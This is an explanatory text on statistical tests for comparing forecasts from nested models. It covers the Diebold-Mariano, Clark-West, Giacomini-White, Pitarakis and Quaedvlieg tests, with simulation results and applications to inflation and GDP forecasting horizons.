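Two models are nested if the larger one becomes the smaller one when some of its coefficients are set to zero. To test whether x predicts y, a researcher compares a benchmark that omits x to a larger model that includes it.

Take the working model at h = 1 with mu = 0 and a useless predictor. The benchmark forecast is zero and the larger model's forecast is b(t)x(t), where b(t) is the slope estimated up to date t. The loss difference is

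d(t) = 2 b(t) x(t) u(t+1) − b(t)² x(t)²

With more data, b(t) approaches zero and the two models give the same errors in the limit, so the loss difference and its variance both go to zero.

Dividing by a standard error does not solve the problem. The first term averages to zero, and the second is a penalty of about sigma²/R for estimating a coefficient whose true value is zero. The standard error of the average is roughly 2 sigma²/√(RP), so the penalty is about ½√(P/R) standard errors. If P equals R, the penalty is about half a standard error, however large the sample.

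An expanding window adds a second problem. The slope b(t) is built from past scores, so each of the first terms multiplies a new score by an accumulation of earlier ones. As in a regression on a random walk, the sum of these terms is not normally distributed.

### Non-standard critical values

*Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2005) derives the large-sample distributions of the test statistics for expanding windows. These depend on P/R and on the number of extra predictors. At longer horizons they generally also depend on the variances and autocorrelations of the scores, so no single table of critical values is enough. The Diebold–Mariano statistic with one extra predictor is an exception, because these unknown quantities cancel. In other cases, researchers can estimate them and simulate the distribution, or use a bootstrap that imposes the null.

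If P/R is very small, the penalty is negligible, b(t) hardly changes during the exercise, and the normal distribution is valid again. Clark and McCracken suggest an upper limit of about 0.1, at which five years of forecasts would require 50 years of earlier data. Most published comparisons have a much higher P/R.

They simulated data modelled on US output growth, with the gap between long and short interest rates as the useless predictor. With R = 100, P = 40 and normal critical values, a Diebold–Mariano test with an intended size of 10 percent rejected about 4 percent of the time at horizons of one and two quarters but 16 percent at twelve. The excess rejections at long horizons come mainly from imprecise estimates of V, so using the correct large-sample distribution does not remove them. In a second design based on inflation, the test using that distribution rejected 24 percent of the time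 at twelve quarters. The bootstrap kept the test's size close to 10 percent.

Power depends on the choice of statistic. One alternative to testing the average loss difference is to test for encompassing. Forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 if the best weighted average of the two gives forecast 2 no weight, in which case e1(e1 − e2) averages to zero. Dividing either average by the larger model's mean squared error, instead of by its own standard error, avoids estimating V. When the interest-rate gap did predict growth four quarters ahead, the Diebold–Mariano test detected it in 34 percent of samples. The encompassing test detected it in 48 percent when divided by the usual standard error and 70 percent when divided by the mean squared error. All three figures use bootstrap critical values.

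Clark and McCracken then applied the tests to US core inflation from 1976 to 2004. Manufacturing capacity utilization improved the forecasts significantly at every horizon.

### Removing the penalty

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, adjust the loss difference for the noise that the larger model adds. They add back the squared gap between the forecasts:

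d(t) + g(t)² = −2 g(t) e1(t+h)

The right-hand side has the form of a score. The gap g(t) is known at date t, so the adjusted difference has mean zero if the benchmark error has an expected value of zero given I(t). Testing whether that mean is zero therefore tests the martingale-difference null. The same condition makes adjusted differences uncorrelated at lag h and beyond, by the argument in the section on overlap. So the cut-off at lag h − 1, which was doubtful for the original statistic, is correct here when the benchmark has no estimated coefficients.

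The simplest case compares a model estimated on a rolling window with a benchmark that always predicts zero, such as the forecast that an exchange rate will not change. The gap then keeps a positive variance, and for one-step forecasts the adjusted differences are martingale differences, so the central limit theorem applies to them.

With an estimated benchmark or an expanding window, normality is only an approximation. Clark and West argue that normal critical values give a size slightly below the intended one, but at longer horizons the test rejects too often. The adjusted difference equals 2e1(e1 − e2), so the test is the same as the encompassing test with the usual standard error. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with normal critical values and an intended size of 10 percent, that test rejected 9 to 13 percent of the time at one and two quarters, up to 15 percent at four, and more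 often still at longer horizons.

### A different hypothesis

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, use the ordinary statistic to test a different hypothesis. The tests above compare accuracy at the true coefficients, and therefore test whether the slope is zero. Giacomini and White compare the forecasts as people make them, with estimation error included. They require a fixed estimation sample or a rolling window of limited length, so that this error does not vanish. The two forecasts then remain different even if the models are nested, and the normal distribution is valid for the statistic.

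Either null hypothesis can be true while the other is false. Including x reduces the expected squared error by beta² Var[x] but adds about sigma²/R in estimation error. With a rolling window of R = 100 observations, the forecasts are equally accurate when x explains about 1 percent of the variance of y, so the Giacomini–White null is true even though x predicts y. If x has no predictive power, the Giacomini–White null is false because the benchmark, which omits x, is more accurate.

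The Giacomini–White hypothesis is the relevant one for choosing a forecasting method, whereas tests of a theory usually concern the slope. Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, developed a bootstrap for the Giacomini–White hypothesis that treats the extra coefficients as small but not zero.

An out-of-sample test may be the wrong tool for the second question. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy Twenty Years Later*, Diebold writes that he and Mariano intended their test for comparing forecasts, not models. He considers full-sample comparisons of models simpler and more convincing. The regressions in the earlier sections use every observation to estimate the slope, whereas an out-of-sample test uses only the last P dates to evaluate the predictor.

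### Unequal subsamples

In the paper on multi-step forecasts cited in the first section, Pitarakis keeps the expanding window and the null of a zero slope but restores a normal statistic. He splits the forecast period into two unequal parts and computes

average of e1² − ½ [average of e1e2 in part one + average of e1e2 in part two]

With equal parts, this is the usual encompassing average, and its variance vanishes if the predictor is useless. With unequal parts, the two halves of the expression weight the dates differently. When both errors approach the same u(t), the large-sample variance of the expression, multiplied by P, is

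(1 − 2m)² / [4m(1 − m)] × long-run variance of u²

where m is the share of forecasts in part one and the long-run variance is the variance of u² plus twice all its autocovariances. The first factor is 0.042 at m = 0.40 and 0.010 at m = 0.45. This remaining noise is larger than the effects of estimation error in a big sample, so the standardized statistic is normal at any fixed horizon, whether or not the predictor is persistent. Power is higher when m is close to one half because there is less noise, but m cannot equal one half.

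Pitarakis simulated 10,000 samples of 500 observations and used the first quarter of each to start the forecasts.

| Horizon | Useless predictor, m = 0.30 | Useless predictor, m = 0.45 | Slope 0.2, m = 0.30 | Slope 0.2, m = 0.45 | Slope 0.2, m = 0.45, rho = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 10.3% | 56.7% | 87.3% | 28.6% |
| 12 | 13.2% | 10.6% | 55.5% | 84.1% | 28.1% |
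| 24 | 13.1% | 11.3% | 55.4% | 82.2% | 27.9% |

*Rejection rates of Pitarakis's test with an intended size of 10 percent; rho is 0.95 except in the last column*

Size is accurate at m = 0.45 even 24 steps ahead. Power falls between one and four steps ahead but hardly changes after that, partly because the design keeps the slope at 0.2 at every horizon and the error variance barely grows beyond four steps. If the predictor's effect faded with the horizon, power would fall further.

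The method also assumes that the error variance is the same in both parts. If it is not, the expression has a mean of (½ − m) times the difference in variance (part two minus part one) when the predictor is useless. Suppose the errors are normal, m is 0.45, there are 375 one-step forecasts, and the variance is 25 percent higher in part two. A test with an intended size of 10 percent then rejects about 58 percent of the time, according to the large-sample formulas. Volatility that clusters around a stable average does not cause this problem.

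### Does global inflation help?

Pitarakis applied the test to inflation in 23 countries, using quarterly data for 1970–2023. The benchmark forecasts a country's inflation over the next year from its own past, and the larger model adds the average inflation rate of all the countries.

The larger model was more accurate in 16 countries. Its root mean squared error was 20 percent lower than the benchmark's in Italy and 16 percent lower in the United Kingdom, but 10 percent higher in the United States and 32 percent higher in Japan. According to the test, global inflation helps at the 5 percent level in 15 countries with m = 0.40 and in 19 with m = 0.45. The four exceptions with m = 0.45 are the United States, Japan, France and Germany.

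For some countries the result depends on m. Denmark's p-value is 0.43 with m = 0.40 and below 0.001 with m = 0.45. Denmark, Finland and Austria all have significant results at m = 0.45 even though the larger model's forecasts were slightly worse. Both can be true, because global inflation may have a real effect that is too small to offset the error added by estimating it. But the forecast period ends with the inflation surge of the early 2020s, which probably raised the error variance in part two for many countries, so some of the rejections may be false.

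Other authors avoid the degeneracy in different ways. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add random noise to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, propose a version that is robust to estimation noise even if the researcher does not know how the forecasts were made, which makes it useful for survey forecasts.

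### Testing many horizons together

Researchers often test each horizon separately and report which method forecasts better at each one. With 23 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of falsely favouring one method at least once would be 69 percent. Correlation between tests at neighbouring horizons lowers this chance but leaves it well above 5 percent.

*Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) gives an example from the 170 US series described in the previous section. For the earnings of production workers, direct forecasts had the lower error at most horizons from 2 to 24 months. The difference was significant at only six horizons, and iterated forecasts did better at six others. Such a pattern could arise by chance even if one method were better at every horizon.

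He proposes two joint tests. The first tests for uniform superiority, meaning a lower expected loss at every horizon, and its statistic is the smallest of the separate Diebold–Mariano statistics. The second tests for average superiority, which allows good performance at some horizons to make up for poor performance at others, and the researcher must choose the weights for the horizons. Both tests take their critical values from a bootstrap that accounts for the correlation across horizons.

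The smallest of several statistics tends to be low, so its critical value is also low. If two models are equally accurate at two horizons and the statistics are independent, the 5 percent critical value is 0.76. With 23 independent horizons, it is −1.16. A model can therefore pass the test even if it did slightly worse at some horizons. If a model is much better at one of two horizons and no better at the other, the smaller statistic exceeds 0.76 in 22 percent of samples. A rejection is good evidence against equal accuracy at all horizons, but weaker evidence that the model is better at each one.

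Adding horizons does not always increase power, because the loss differences usually become more variable as the horizon grows. Like the Giacomini–White test, Quaedvlieg's tests exclude expanding windows. When he applied them to the 170 series, he found stronger evidence that iterated forecasts beat direct ones. He attributes many of the inconsistent results across horizons to multiple testing and low power.

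### How far ahead do forecasts contain information?

Both of two rival forecasts may be useless at a long horizon. Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, test for the horizon beyond which a forecast is no better than the average of the series. For an optimal forecast,

mean squared error = variance of y − variance of the forecast

so the forecast is uninformative only if it is constant. The error of an optimal forecast cannot shrink as the horizon grows. A researcher can therefore test h = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stop at the first horizon where the test does not reject, and take the one before it as the maximum.

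The simplest test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and a constant, then uses a HAC standard error in a one-sided test for a positive slope. It needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it also works for surveys. The alternative is to compare the forecast's mean squared error with the variance of y in the evaluation sample, but the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test has almost no power here. The sample average is computed from the evaluation period itself, so a forecast equal to the true average always has a mean squared error at least as large as the sample variance. Breitung and Knüppel correct the critical values for this in the 2018 working version of their paper.

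| Series | True maximum | Forecasts | Ordinary DM | Corrected DM | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak moving average | 1 | 50 | 11% | 62% | 59% |
| Weak moving average | 1 | 100 | 20% | 76% | 79% |
| Strong moving average | 1 | 50 | – | 80% | 94% |
| Strong moving average | 1 | 100 | – | 85% | 96% |
| Faint predictability at two steps | 2 | 50 | – | 25% | 11% |
| Faint predictability at two steps | 2 | 100 | – | 36% | 21% |

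*How often each test found the true maximum horizon in Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, with 100 observations in the first estimation sample*

The corrected test detects weak predictability more often, partly because it rejects a true null too often. In the last two rows, both tests most often give a maximum horizon of one step. The estimated horizon is therefore the furthest at which predictability can be detected in a given sample, and the true limit may be further away.

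Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to the average forecasts that Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead. Forecasts of GDP growth were informative for only about two quarters on average across countries. Across the main macroeconomic variables, the limit was two to four quarters.

The limit also depends on the target. Breitung and Knüppel cite work by Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that forecasts of quarter-to-quarter growth contain little information beyond one quarter, whereas forecasts of four-quarter growth remain informative for about four quarters. Part of the difference arises because four-quarter growth measured two quarters from now includes two quarters that have already happened, so forecasters know half of the outcome even if they can't predict the rest.
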